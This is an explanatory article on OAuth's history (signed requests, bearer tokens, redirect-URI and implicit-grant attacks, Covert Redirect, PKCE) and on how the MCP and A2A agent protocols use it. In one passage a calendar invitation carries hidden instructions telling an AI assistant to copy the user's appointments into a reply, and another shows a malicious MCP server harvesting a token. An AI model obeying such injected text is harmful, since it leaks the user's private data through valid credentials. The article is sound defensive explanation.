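# What the history of OAuth teaches designers of AI agent protocols

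## How OAuth works and where agent protocols use it

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an online account without sharing the password. When a scheduling app asks to see someone's calendar, it usually uses OAuth to request access, get the person's approval and receive a credential. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released the version in general use, OAuth 2.0, in October 2012. In the nearly two decades since the first version, researchers and attackers have found weaknesses in OAuth, many of which its maintainers fixed only years after learning of them.

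AI agents now use OAuth too. An agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks by calling other software, often with access to somebody's accounts. The two most relevant agent protocols here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one AI agent find another and give it tasks. MCP's authorization rules are a selection from OAuth with some additions. In A2A, OAuth is one of several ways for the first agent to prove that it may give the second one tasks. Whether OAuth's old weaknesses carry over to these protocols depends on who sends what to whom, and on who checks it. For example, Ana wants an AI assistant to read her calendar, which the company that hosts it offers to AI applications through an MCP server.

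Before OAuth, the assistant would have asked Ana for her calendar password and logged in as her. Aaron Parecki, a specialist in OAuth, calls this the "password anti-pattern". *Evolution, not Revolution* (Parecki, 2026) illustrates it with Yelp and with Facebook as it was around 2010. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several drawbacks. The assistant has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets access to everything the password opens, so Ana cannot restrict it to reading, or to a month. She can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of those programs exposes the password and all the data behind it. Parecki adds that nothing would stop such a program from changing the password or deleting the account.

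OAuth replaces the shared password with a separate credential for each program and divides the work among four parties. Ana is the user, which the standard calls the "resource owner". The assistant is the client, the program requesting access. The authorization server, here the calendar company's login service, logs Ana in, gets her approval and issues credentials. The resource server holds the calendar and checks the credential on every request. One company may run both servers, even on one machine. Several resource servers may also accept credentials from the same authorization server, so the calendar company's login service might cover its mail and file storage too.

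The credential is an access token, a string that represents a grant of a particular kind of access for a particular length of time. The client usually cannot read the token's contents. The resource server either looks up the token or, if the token contains the terms of the grant and a signature, verifies the signature.

### The authorization code flow

OAuth 2.0 offers four ways to obtain a token. One of them, the client credentials grant, is for programs that act on their own behalf. A program that acts for a person usually uses the authorization code flow, in which some messages travel through the person's browser and others go directly from the program to a server.

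The assistant first needs an identifier that the authorization server recognizes. Traditionally a developer registers the program by hand and receives one. The assistant then sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with a request like this one (shortened, with line breaks added and web addresses left unencoded):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=assistant-42
    &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
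    &scope=calendar.read
    &state=q81z
Host: login.calendar.example
```

The first value, `response_type=code`, asks for an authorization code. `client_id` identifies the assistant and lets the authorization server look up the name it shows Ana. `redirect_uri` is the address where the server will send her browser afterwards. `scope` states the kind of access requested, using labels that the authorization server defines. The server may grant a different scope, but it must then report what it granted. `state` is a value that the assistant makes up and the server returns unchanged. If the assistant picks a fresh, unguessable value each time and remembers which browser it belongs to, it can tell the response to its own request from one that somebody else has inserted.

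Ana now sees a page from `login.calendar.example`. She logs in there, so the assistant never handles her password, and she approves or refuses. If she approves, the authorization server redirects her browser:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://assistant.example/callback
    ?code=K7f2
    &state=q81z
```

The browser follows the redirect and so delivers the code to the assistant. The code does not open the calendar. It is good only for an exchange, and Hardt's rules hem it in: it should live for ten minutes at most, it works once, and it belongs to the `client_id` and `redirect_uri` of the original request. If someone presents it a second time, the authorization server must refuse and should revoke any tokens that it has already issued for it. The assistant makes the exchange over a direct connection, without the browser:

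```
POST /token
Host: login.calendar.example

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=K7f2
&redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
&client_id=assistant-42
```

The redirect address appears again because the authorization server compares it with the first one, and the two must be identical. A client that can keep a secret also proves its identity at this point with a credential of its own. An assistant that runs on its maker's servers can do that. A desktop program cannot, since every user has a copy of it and of anything hidden inside; OAuth calls such a program a public client. If everything matches, the reply contains the token:

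```
{ "access_token": "T9x4",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "R3m8",
  "scope": "calendar.read" }
```

From then on the assistant attaches the access token to each request that it sends to the resource server:

```
POST /mcp
Host: mcp.calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer T9x4
```

"Bearer" means anyone who holds the token can use it, with no further proof. This access token expires after an hour. The assistant can then send the refresh token, a longer-lived string, to the authorization server and get a new access token without involving Ana. It never sends the refresh token to the calendar.

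Hardt explains that the extra step of exchanging a code for an access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other people or programs might get at it, and lets the authorization server authenticate the client before issuing the token.

All of this is safe only if somebody checks the right values at each of five points. The 2012 flow covers some of those points better than others.

| What someone has to check | What the 2012 messages offer for the check | What can happen to Ana if it fails |
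| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is asking | `client_id`, plus the client's own secret if it can keep one | She approves a program that poses as her assistant |
| Where the code goes | `redirect_uri`, compared with a registered address and repeated in the exchange | Her browser delivers the code to an attacker |
| Which server answers | Nothing: the redirect carries only `code` and `state` | Her assistant takes a code from one authorization server and sends it to another, which an attacker controls |
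| Who started the request | `state`, which is recommended but not compulsory | Her assistant ends up connected to an attacker's account |
| Where the token is valid | Nothing: `scope` describes a kind of access, not a particular service | A service that receives her token uses it at a different service |

The two empty entries are a bigger problem for an AI assistant than they were for a client that dealt with a single provider, because an assistant may deal with dozens of providers, including some its makers have never heard of.

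### How MCP fits onto OAuth

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that AI application developers would not have to write a separate connector for every service. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to a release announcement from the project that maintains the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In MCP, the AI application is called the host. Model Context Protocol gives Claude Code as an example. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and Model Context Protocol makes these clients responsible for keeping the servers separate. Ana's assistant therefore runs one MCP client for her calendar and another for her mail. A server offers data, ready-made prompts, and tools, which are functions the model can call, such as one that lists events. The distinction between host and client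 hardly matters for OAuth, because the assistant as a whole is the program that asks for access.

An MCP server can be a process on Ana's own computer or a remote service. A local server usually exchanges messages with the host through the process's standard input and output (STDIO). Under the November 2025 rules of Model Context Protocol, such a server should take its credentials from its environment instead of using the OAuth flow. In practice, the credential is often an API key, a fixed secret string, stored in a settings file. The OAuth flow applies to remote servers. In the current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the MCP server is the resource server and the MCP client is the OAuth client. The authorization server may be hosted with the MCP server or run by someone else.

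What differs from ordinary OAuth is the lack of any prior acquaintance. The developer of a conventional scheduling app registers it with a calendar provider and writes the provider's addresses into the program. Ana can point her assistant at an MCP server that nobody at the assistant's company has seen before. MCP therefore puts a discovery stage in front of the flow. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows it with a desktop assistant that fetches a document from a company file store, and Ana's case runs the same way. Her assistant begins by sending a request with no token at all, and the calendar's MCP server turns it down with directions:

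```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://mcp.calendar.example/
        .well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    scope="calendar.read"
```

The assistant fetches the file at that address and finds a list of authorization servers. It picks one and fetches a second file, in which that server lists its endpoints and the features that it supports. It still has no `client_id` there. Under the current rules it can use a web address of its own as the identifier, provided that a file at that address describes the program; MCP calls the file a client ID metadata document. Only then does the assistant open Ana's browser, with a longer request than the one above:

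```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
    &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
    &scope=calendar.read
    &state=q81z
    &code_challenge=9bE1
    &code_challenge_method=S256
    &resource=https://mcp.calendar.example
Host: login.calendar.example
```

The two `code_challenge` values belong to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which uses a one-time secret to tie the authorization code to the client that began the request. `resource` names the service the assistant wants a token for, called the token's audience. An MCP server must reject any token meant for a different audience. The redirect that brings the code back can also carry `iss` (issuer), which identifies the authorization server that sent it. The assistant must compare this with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser, and if they differ, it must not send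 the code anywhere. So in its specification, MCP has filled both empty entries in the table.

Dissanayaka, who designs identity systems at the software company WSO2, counts the discovery stage as a protection too, because the assistant does not have to guess where to ask for permission and nobody can persuade it to ask in the wrong place. This is true as long as the MCP server is trustworthy. A malicious server can publish any addresses, and the assistant relies on that server, the party it has least reason to trust, to learn where to send Ana.

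The calendar company might also not run an MCP server at all. Suppose that a small software firm runs one, and that it fetches Ana's events from the calendar company's ordinary programming interface. The firm's server is then a resource server toward the assistant and an OAuth client toward the calendar company. The March 2025 rules, Model Context Protocol (2025), describe how the two halves interlock:

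1. The assistant starts an OAuth flow with the MCP server.
2. The MCP server redirects Ana's browser to the calendar company's authorization server, where she approves.
3. The browser returns to the MCP server with a code, which the MCP server exchanges for a token of its own.
4. The MCP server issues a different token to the assistant, linked to the first, and completes the original flow.

The assistant now holds a token for the MCP server, and the MCP server holds a separate token for the calendar company. MCP forbids the server to pass the assistant's token along, and Dissanayaka describes the server as a new OAuth client that must obtain its own credential for the next service. The calendar company receives the request from the software firm, so the page where the user gives consent names that firm and may not mention the assistant. A program in this position can also become a confused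 deputy, which means it is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns of this risk for MCP servers that act as intermediaries to other companies' services.

The scheduling app's developers decided in advance which requests it would make, but the AI assistant's requests depend on what its model reads, some of which comes from strangers. No message in the flow reflects this difference. It exposes the assistant to prompt injection, which is text placed in an AI model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, somebody could send Ana a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to look up her appointments for the month and copy them into a reply. If the model obeys, the calendar server receives a request from the right client, with a valid token, for the right audience and within the approved scope,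 so all five checks succeed. OAuth cannot detect the attack, but it still limits the damage, since a token for reading the calendar cannot be used to delete it or open Ana's mail. Dissanayaka makes the related point that OAuth records consent once, when Ana approves, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured.

### The revisions of MCP

MCP did not start out with these protections. Its rules on authorization have changed with every revision since the first:

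- November 2024: no authorization rules; Model Context Protocol (2024) left the matter out of the core specification.
- March 2025: rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0, with PKCE compulsory for all clients.
- June 2025: a separate authorization server issues the tokens, as Parecki (2025) summarized, and clients must name a token's audience.
- November 2025: client ID metadata documents, for clients and servers with no earlier relationship.
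- July 2026: clients must check the issuer when a response names one, and dynamic client registration, an automatic and often anonymous way to get a `client_id`, is deprecated.

The July 2026 revision is still current. The Model Context Protocol project plans to release the next one on March 30, 2027, according to its November post on the release schedule.

Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a remote server that requires no token still conforms to the standard. A server that does support authorization "should" follow the standard's authorization rules. In internet standards, "should" means that developers may depart from a rule if they have a good reason and understand the consequences, while "must" allows no exceptions. Many of the individual protections are "musts", but they apply only when a server implements the authorization rules.

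### What A2A leaves to others

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, and gave it to the Linux Foundation on June 23 of that year, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Suppose Ana's assistant is handing the planning of a trip to a travel company's agent. It first reads that agent's Agent Card, a structured file with the agent's name, address and skills. In the version that Google Cloud documents, the card also has fields for the security schemes the agent accepts. A2A's early documentation gives OAuth 2.0, bearer tokens, API keys and plain passwords as examples. The A2A specification doesn't cover how the assistant obtains a credential. It does cover the next step, in which the assistant attaches the credential to its requests and the travel agent's server must authenticate each one. Version 1.0 keeps this division, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a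 guide from the software vendor API7.

A2A messages do not state who the user is, either, so the travel agent can learn about Ana's identity only from the credential. The protocol also does not define what a credential permits. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, quotes the protocol's current text, which leaves authorization boundaries to "each agent's authorization model". An A2A agent can therefore conform to the protocol whether it restricts access as tightly as the strictest MCP server or accepts one API key for everything. Developers who choose OAuth have to implement the whole flow described above and supply the checks themselves.

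## The design of OAuth 1.0 and 2.0, and what it left undecided

Like A2A after it, OAuth 2.0 left security decisions to its implementers. This was partly a reaction to OAuth 1.0, which had prescribed in great detail how a client must sign each request.

### Signed requests in OAuth 1.0

A small group of web developers finished OAuth 1.0 in October 2007 and revised it in June 2009 to fix a flaw in the approval step. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the revised text in 2010. Eran Hammer-Lahav, known as Eran Hammer by 2012, edited it.

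In *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010), the client has two secrets. It shares one with the server from registration and receives the other with the token after the user approves access. In the usual method, HMAC-SHA1, the client uses both secrets to sign its requests but doesn't send the secrets themselves. The server, which also knows both, computes the signature again and checks that it matches.

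Suppose that Ana's assistant had existed in 2010 and wanted to search her May events for "team lunch". It would have sent this:

```
GET /events?month=5&q=team%20lunch
Host: api.calendar.example
Authorization: OAuth
    oauth_consumer_key="assistant-42",
    oauth_token="T9x4",
    oauth_signature_method="HMAC-SHA1",
    oauth_timestamp="1273000000",
    oauth_nonce="n5c8",
    oauth_signature="..."
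```

To fill in the last value, the assistant follows these steps:

1. It collects all the parameters from the web address and the `Authorization` header, except the signature itself. If the message body contains form data, it adds those too.
2. It percent-encodes each name and value, which means replacing special characters with a percent sign and a number. It sorts the pairs and joins them with `=` and `&`.
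3. It percent-encodes the result again and puts the request method and the encoded address in front.
4. It feeds this string into HMAC-SHA1, a function that produces a short code from a text and a key. The key consists of the two secrets joined by `&`.

For Ana's request, the string in step 3 looks like this, with line breaks added:

```
GET&https%3A%2F%2Fapi.calendar.example%2Fevents&
month%3D5%26oauth_consumer_key%3Dassistant-42%26
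oauth_nonce%3Dn5c8%26oauth_signature_method%3DHMAC-SHA1%26
oauth_timestamp%3D1273000000%26oauth_token%3DT9x4%26
q%3Dteam%2520lunch
```

Someone who intercepts the request learns the token but not the secrets, so they cannot sign a different request. Resending the same request also fails, because the server rejects any combination of token, timestamp and nonce (a random value used once) that it has already received. The signed string also includes the server's address, so a request signed for one server will not work on another.

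The hard part is producing exactly the same string as the server. The space in "team lunch" has become `%2520` because the assistant encoded it twice. The first encoding must produce `%20`, not the `+` that web forms often use. The letters in the codes must be capitals, and the address must omit a standard port number but include any other. Hammer-Lahav warns that the encoding functions in web frameworks may follow different rules. One wrong character changes the whole signature, and comparing the two signatures does not show which character was wrong. The original instructions also contained a mistake that would have made clients encode the finished signature twice.

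In October 2010, David Recordon of Facebook wrote that generating signatures was the part developers had found too difficult (quoted in Laurie, 2010). Jesse Emery gives a more mundane reason in a developers' discussion, *oAuth 2.0 / Eran Hammer's Resignation* (Willmott, 2012), saying that with signatures, developers could no longer just use a browser to look at a server's response. But Twitter began to require OAuth of all third-party applications at the end of August 2010, and Hammer-Lahav took this as proof that developers could learn to sign if they had a strong enough reason.

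Signing also gave limited protection. The signature does not cover most message bodies, so an attacker who can alter traffic may be able to change the text of a new calendar event without invalidating the signature. Signing also does not hide the request from an eavesdropper. The server has to store the secrets in readable form, so a thief who copies that database can act for every user. OAuth 1.0 also included a method called PLAINTEXT, in which the client sends both secrets over an encrypted connection instead of signing the request.

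### From signatures to bearer tokens

Engineers at Microsoft, Yahoo and Google based a new design on encrypted connections. *OAuth Web Resource Authorization Profiles* (Hardt, Tom and colleagues, 2010), a draft known as OAuth WRAP, has the client attach a short-lived token to its request without signing anything. TLS, the system behind "https" addresses, encrypts the connection. It stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic, and it lets the client check a certificate showing that the server controls the name in the address.

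WRAP also suited companies with many servers. To check the usual kind of OAuth 1.0 signature, a server needs the client's secrets. In WRAP, the authorization server can write the terms of the grant into the token and sign it once, and every resource server can verify the token without those secrets. WRAP allows any token format that both kinds of server support, so a company can reuse one that its systems already handle.

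WRAP became the basis for OAuth 2.0, according to OAuth Wiki's *OAuth WRAP*. An early IETF draft of OAuth 2.0 still offered signed requests alongside bearer tokens. Signing then moved into a separate IETF draft, which never became a standard. The 2012 standard shows examples of both a signed request and a bearer token request, but only bearer tokens got a finished companion specification, which Hardt wrote with M. Jones of Microsoft.

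Hammer-Lahav had argued against this direction on the working group's mailing list. In *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* (2010), he wrote that many people could not or did not want to use HTTPS, and that OAuth should work for them too. Another participant in the thread, Tim Freeman, saw a drawback to signing. If a program has to sign with its own key, it can pass part of its work to a second program only by handing over the key, which gives the second program too much power.

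Yaron Goland, a co-author of WRAP, replied to Hammer-Lahav in *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*. He granted that some developers turn off certificate checks, so that their programs accept an impostor's server, but asked what signatures would protect in that case. He said he had not yet seen a use case that justified inventing a new signing mechanism. In Goland's scenario, the impostor could read Ana's events under either version of OAuth, but a bearer token would also let him make his own requests until it expired. OAuth 1.0 signatures would prevent those requests unless he had also intercepted the token's secret when the server first sent it.

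In 2012, OAuth relied on TLS for its security but did not require it at every step. Hardt requires TLS wherever a client sends a token or exchanges a code for one. He only recommends it for the redirect address, where the browser delivers the code, because setting up TLS was still "a significant hurdle for many client developers".

### What the 2012 standard left open

Signing was not the only thing that OAuth 2.0 stopped prescribing. Hardt writes that the standard by itself is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations", meaning that a client written for one provider may not work with another. His text leaves five matters largely to each provider:

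| Matter | What the standard provides | What the freedom offers a large provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token format | A token may be any string, of any length | It can keep the tokens that its systems already use |
| Meaning of scopes | Each authorization server defines its own labels | It can fit permissions to its product, whether a calendar or a bank account |
| Client registration | Developers typically fill in a web form of the provider's design | It decides whom to admit and can make developers accept legal terms |
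| Server discovery | Developers typically find the server addresses in the provider's documentation | It can arrange its servers as it likes and needs no lookup service |
| Token checking | The resource server must check expiry and scope, by a method that it arranges with the authorization server | It can look up each token centrally, which makes cancelling one easy, or verify a signature and save the lookup |

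A former project manager of the OAuth server at Yandex, a Russian internet company, defends this freedom in *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012), arguing that real services differ too much for one detailed scheme. But he points out that, as a result, nobody can write a general OAuth library that completes the whole flow with an arbitrary service. A web browser can talk to almost any web server without prior arrangement, and he expects the same of anything called a protocol. Even a token's scope doesn't fully determine what the token allows, since a service may restrict it further based on its own criteria, such as a choice the user has made.

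Companies with older login systems pushed the text of OAuth 2.0 to become more general. Jordan Reed, whose company had built two ways of combining OAuth 1.0 with the corporate login standard SAML, describes how this happened in the discussion that Willmott started. Early drafts of OAuth 2.0 specified how to combine it with SAML. Other companies then asked about their own systems, and the text grew more general until it described only how such a combination could work. Reed would have preferred the specific version.

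### Hammer's resignation and the replies

Hammer resigned as lead author and editor in June 2012, removed his name from the specification and explained himself in a blog post on July 26. Hammer (2012) names no single incident and calls it a "death by a thousand cuts", after three years and more than two dozen drafts. He makes three main charges:

- The working group could not agree on details and settled for a framework instead of a protocol. Hammer counts the change of name among its compromises, along with the warning about interoperability, in a passage that participants in Willmott's discussion quote.
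- Tokens are less secure than before, because the specification has no signatures and relies on TLS alone. Carvalho (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*, passes on this excerpt.
- The simplification is an illusion, since clients that no longer sign requests now have to keep track of tokens that expire and renew them.

He also predicted that OAuth 2.0 would spread widely for lack of alternatives and that major security failures would probably follow within a couple of years, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*.

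Several people in Willmott's discussion thought he was exaggerating. Rob Richards called a standard that is both simple and fully interoperable "a pipe dream". He noted that work on server discovery was under way and told those who missed signatures to add them as an extension. Francois Lascelles, who installed such systems for companies, wanted OAuth to handle only issuing tokens and leave the rest open, because his customers combined it with other security products. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check*, written by an analyst who also chaired a group building on OAuth 2.0, argues that a framework allows uses its designers did not foresee. Its examples include OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to log in, and experiments with cancelling tokens and passing authority along a chain of programs.

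Hammer was right about interoperability, and the standard itself had acknowledged the problem. In *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API*, Parecki (2015) found that most implementations still did not work with one another, but were often similar enough for developers to move between them without learning many new concepts. This helps explain why the problem did not stop OAuth from spreading. A developer can read the documentation and adjust the program, but similarity helps much less when software has to connect to an unfamiliar service by itself.

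Security failures followed, but the missing signatures do not explain all of them. Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook* connects Hammer's warning with an early attack in which the researcher Egor Homakov used a flaw in the Chrome browser to steal login credentials. Signing requests to a resource server does not protect an authorization code as it passes through the browser, and the 2009 flaw affected a version of OAuth that did sign its requests. Signing does protect against the use of stolen tokens, because a token is then useless to anyone who lacks the secret. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues return to this idea in the current guidance, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. They recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the client proves that it holds a particular secret. They also rule out unencrypted redirects, except to a program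 on the user's own device.

Those who expected extensions to repair OAuth 2.0 were also right. PKCE and the `resource` parameter add to the 2012 messages without changing the basic flow. Hardt made this possible by requiring authorization servers to ignore request parameters they do not recognize, so that a new client can still work with an old server. But an old server therefore also ignores a new protection without reporting an error. A client that sends `code_challenge` or `resource` gets a normal-looking reply and may wrongly assume that the protection applies. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) intend *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* to replace the 2012 standard, but it is still a draft fourteen years after that standard was published.

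### Servers that the developer knew in advance

The gaps did less harm when a person filled them before the program went into use. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that OAuth at first assumed fixed relationships. Developers gave the client its servers' addresses when they deployed it, and trust among the parties rested on those addresses. The client used TLS to check that it had reached them. A certificate can show that the assistant has reached `login.calendar.example`, but not that Ana's calendar company uses that address for logins, which the developer knew from the documentation.

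The assumption had weakened long before AI agents appeared. An email program, for instance, may connect to many providers through the same standard interface, and Lodderstedt and colleagues mention extensions that support such uses by automating registration and publishing server addresses. Still, the user of an email program normally chooses the provider. An AI assistant that looks for tools while it works may choose a server that neither its user nor its developers have heard of.

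Suppose Ana's assistant follows the 2012 rules, plus a discovery step, and its maker has registered it with her calendar company. She asks it to find a date for a dinner, and it picks a scheduling tool from an online directory, but the tool is run by an attacker. When the assistant connects, the tool's server responds that it requires a token and gives `login.calendar.example` as the place to get one. Ana sees her calendar company's real login page with her assistant's real name on it, and approves. The assistant receives a bearer token for her calendar and sends it to the tool's server. Although every certificate in this exchange is valid, the attacker uses the token to read her appointments.

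Hammer-Lahav raised this problem in *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* in September 2010. With signatures, the attacker would have received only a request signed for the tool's own address, which the calendar would reject. He knew of two ways to make bearer tokens safe with discovery. The client could ask whether it may send the token to each new resource, which he thought very inefficient. Or it could follow a policy listing where tokens may go, as browsers do with cookies, which he expected to fail.

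MCP keeps bearer tokens, but the assistant names the tool's server in the `resource` parameter, so the calendar company can refuse the request or issue a token that its calendar will not accept. If the company's authorization server follows only the 2012 standard, it ignores the parameter and the attack still succeeds.

A2A has no equivalent rule. Two companies that exchange credentials beforehand have the kind of fixed relationship that OAuth 2.0 assumed in 2012, but an agent that discovers a new partner through that partner's Agent Card does not.

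## Redirect addresses and stolen authorization codes

When Ana approves her assistant's request, the authorization server sends her browser and the code to the redirect URI in that request. But the request is just a web address, which anyone can write. The assistant's `client_id` is not secret, so an attacker can combine it with his own redirect URI and send Ana the link. She will see her calendar company's real login page and her assistant's real name. Whether the code then goes to the attacker depends on how carefully the authorization server checks the redirect URI.

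### Patterns instead of full addresses

Some authorization servers let developers register a pattern instead of a complete address. One pattern can cover several addresses, and the client can add details of its own to the end. Lodderstedt and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose the assistant's maker registers the pattern `https://*.assistant.example/*` to allow any subdomain of `assistant.example`. If the server lets `*` stand for any characters at all, this address matches too, even though it belongs to `attacker.example`:

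```
https://attacker.example/.assistant.example/
```

Once Ana approves, her browser delivers the code there. Some authorization servers skip the approval page for a client the user has approved before. In that case, Ana only has to open the link.

If the assistant is a public client, the attacker can exchange the code himself. He sends the assistant's `client_id` and the redirect URI from his link, which matches the original as the 2012 rules require. If the assistant has a secret, he cannot do this, but he can start his own session with the assistant and insert Ana's code. The assistant then exchanges it and shows him her calendar. The provider should catch this when it compares redirect URIs, because the assistant sends its usual address but the code was issued for the attacker's. But Lodderstedt and colleagues report that providers very often skip the comparison, perhaps because the standard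 does not make its purpose clear. In slides from 2023, Innocenti lists a faulty check at this stage as one of three conditions for taking over an account.

Patterns can fail even when the server interprets them correctly. An outdated DNS record might point `old.assistant.example` to a hosting service that the assistant's maker no longer uses. Anyone who claims that name at the hosting service controls an address that fits the pattern. A server and a browser may also interpret the same odd address differently, so the server approves one site and the browser opens another. *Make Redirection Evil Again*, a 2019 study of 50 OAuth providers, found such problems at many large ones, with over 10,000 client apps and tens of millions of users.

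### Open redirectors and the implicit grant

An attacker may be able to use an address on the client's own site if it has an open redirector, a page that forwards the browser to whatever address it finds in a parameter. Websites build these pages, for instance, to return people to the page they wanted before logging in. If the assistant's callback page forwards browsers to the address after `next=`, the attacker can use a redirect URI on `assistant.example` and still receive what arrives there.

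This was especially dangerous with the implicit grant, another of OAuth 2.0's four ways to obtain a token, designed for programs that run entirely inside a web page. The client asks for `response_type=token`, and the authorization server puts the access token straight into the redirect, without first issuing a code to exchange for it. The token follows a `#`, in a part of the address called the fragment, which browsers do not send to web servers. But if a server redirects the browser to an address without a fragment, the browser attaches the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that browsers' treatment of fragments, on which the implicit grant's security depended, has changed since OAuth 2.0 came out.

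Their attack would work on Ana like this:

1. She opens a link that asks for `response_type=token` and has the redirect URI `https://assistant.example/callback?next=https://attacker.example/`.
2. The authorization server has the pattern `https://assistant.example/callback?*` on file. The address matches, so the server sends her browser there with `#access_token=T9x4` at the end.
3. The assistant's site forwards the browser to `https://attacker.example/`.
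4. The browser reattaches the fragment and opens `https://attacker.example/#access_token=T9x4`, where a script reads the token.

A client that always uses the code flow is also vulnerable if the authorization server accepts `response_type=token` for that client, because the attacker writes the link and chooses that value. Homakov (2013) describes attacking Facebook this way with another researcher. They changed `code` to `token` and used a redirect URI on facebook.com, which Facebook accepted for every app. A script there moved the token from the fragment into the ordinary part of the address, and a Chrome bug revealed that address to the attackers' page. The attack worked for any app the victim had already authorized.

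### What was new about Covert Redirect

In May 2014, an attack through open redirectors drew press coverage under the name "Covert Redirect". Wang Jing, a doctoral student in mathematics at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, described it on the blog tetraph (2014) and listed Facebook, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and GitHub among the affected providers. A victim would see a genuine Facebook window asking for approval, but the data would go to the attacker. *Serious security flaw in OAuth and OpenID discovered* (Low and Rosenblatt, 2014), published on the news site CNET, presented the flaw as a successor to Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL.

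People had known of the attack for at least six years, according to Sakimura (2014) in *Covert Redirect is not new but.. A risk analysis and recommendations*. The IETF's own list of threats, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, 2013), had described it sixteen months earlier, along with the remedy of making clients register the full redirect URI. Bray (2014), in *Security Farce*, complained that even someone who understood OAuth well could hardly tell what Wang Jing was claiming.

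The comparison with Heartbleed was also exaggerated. The security company Symantec pointed out that attackers could exploit Heartbleed by sending requests to an unpatched server, whereas Covert Redirect required them to find a susceptible application and get a user to click. Sakimura added that the attack fails if the client uses the code flow and has a secret. Low and Rosenblatt conceded near the end of their article that the flaw was less severe than Heartbleed.

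The companies' replies to Wang Jing showed why a known flaw had lasted so long. Facebook said it understood the risks but could not fix the problem soon "short of forcing every single application on the platform to use a whitelist". Microsoft said the fault was on another company's site and suggested reporting it there. Wang Jing thought neither clients nor providers had much reason to act. The owner of a client would have to pay for the repair, and could argue that the provider's login page made the attack convincing. The provider saw a fault on someone else's website and would need all its clients to cooperate.

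Sakimura blamed the implementations, not the protocol. But he noted that OAuth 2.0 let the query, the part of an address after the question mark, differ from the registered version. An open redirector takes its destination from the query, so a provider could follow the standard and still accept the attacker's address. The login standard OpenID Connect already required the whole address to match, and Sakimura recommended the same for OAuth.

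### Exact matching and the end of the implicit grant

The fix is to compare the redirect URI with the registered one character by character. Exact matching was practical long before the IETF required it. *Covert Redirect* (2014), a blog post by a developer of OAuth server software, quotes the rule that the software had followed for over a year: "No sub URLs, no query strings. Nothing." The IETF's guidance made exact matching a "must" only in January 2025, in the document by Lodderstedt and colleagues, twelve years after the IETF's list of threats had recommended registering full addresses.

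Under the same guidance, clients "should not" use the implicit grant unless they can prevent both the leaks and the insertion of stolen tokens. OAuth 2.1 drops the grant and requires redirect addresses to match exactly, according to the software vendor Curity's *OAuth 2.1*. The working group aims to submit the OAuth 2.1 draft, by Hardt and colleagues, to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

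Exact matching has one exception, the port number in a redirect address on the user's own computer, and it matters for AI assistants. A desktop program usually receives the code by running a small web server on that computer, at an address such as `http://127.0.0.1:49152/callback`, where `49152` is the port. The program takes whichever port is free, so the next request may use `53817` instead. The authorization server must ignore that difference and compare everything else. Archestra's *MCP OAuth 2.1 Quick Reference* warns that if a server insists on the same port, the flow breaks every time an MCP client restarts.

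The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopts these repairs. It requires clients to have registered redirect URIs, and the OAuth 2.1 draft it builds on requires the URI in a request to match a registered one exactly. For a desktop assistant, however, a match shows only that the code will go to the user's computer, not which program there will receive it.

### How PKCE makes a stolen code useless

Phones had the same problem. An app could register a private kind of address, such as one beginning with `assistant:`, and a malicious app could register the same one and receive the code. Since phone apps are public clients, no secret protected the exchange. Attackers were already exploiting this when Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, published PKCE as a standard. With PKCE, the client makes up a new secret for each request, called the code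 verifier. From it, the client calculates a second string, the code challenge:

```
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))
```

SHA-256 is a hash function. It turns any text into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to a long random input. BASE64URL writes those bytes in characters that are safe in a web address. The standard gives this example:

```
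code_verifier  = dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
code_challenge = E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

In Ana's case, the flow now runs as follows:

1. The assistant generates 32 random bytes, writes them as a 43-character verifier and keeps it to itself.
2. It calculates the challenge and includes it in the authorization request, with `code_challenge_method=S256` to identify the formula.
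3. After Ana approves, the authorization server records the challenge with the code and sends the code to the redirect URI.
4. The assistant sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server over a direct, encrypted connection.
5. The server applies the formula to the verifier. If the result differs from the recorded challenge, it refuses to issue a token.

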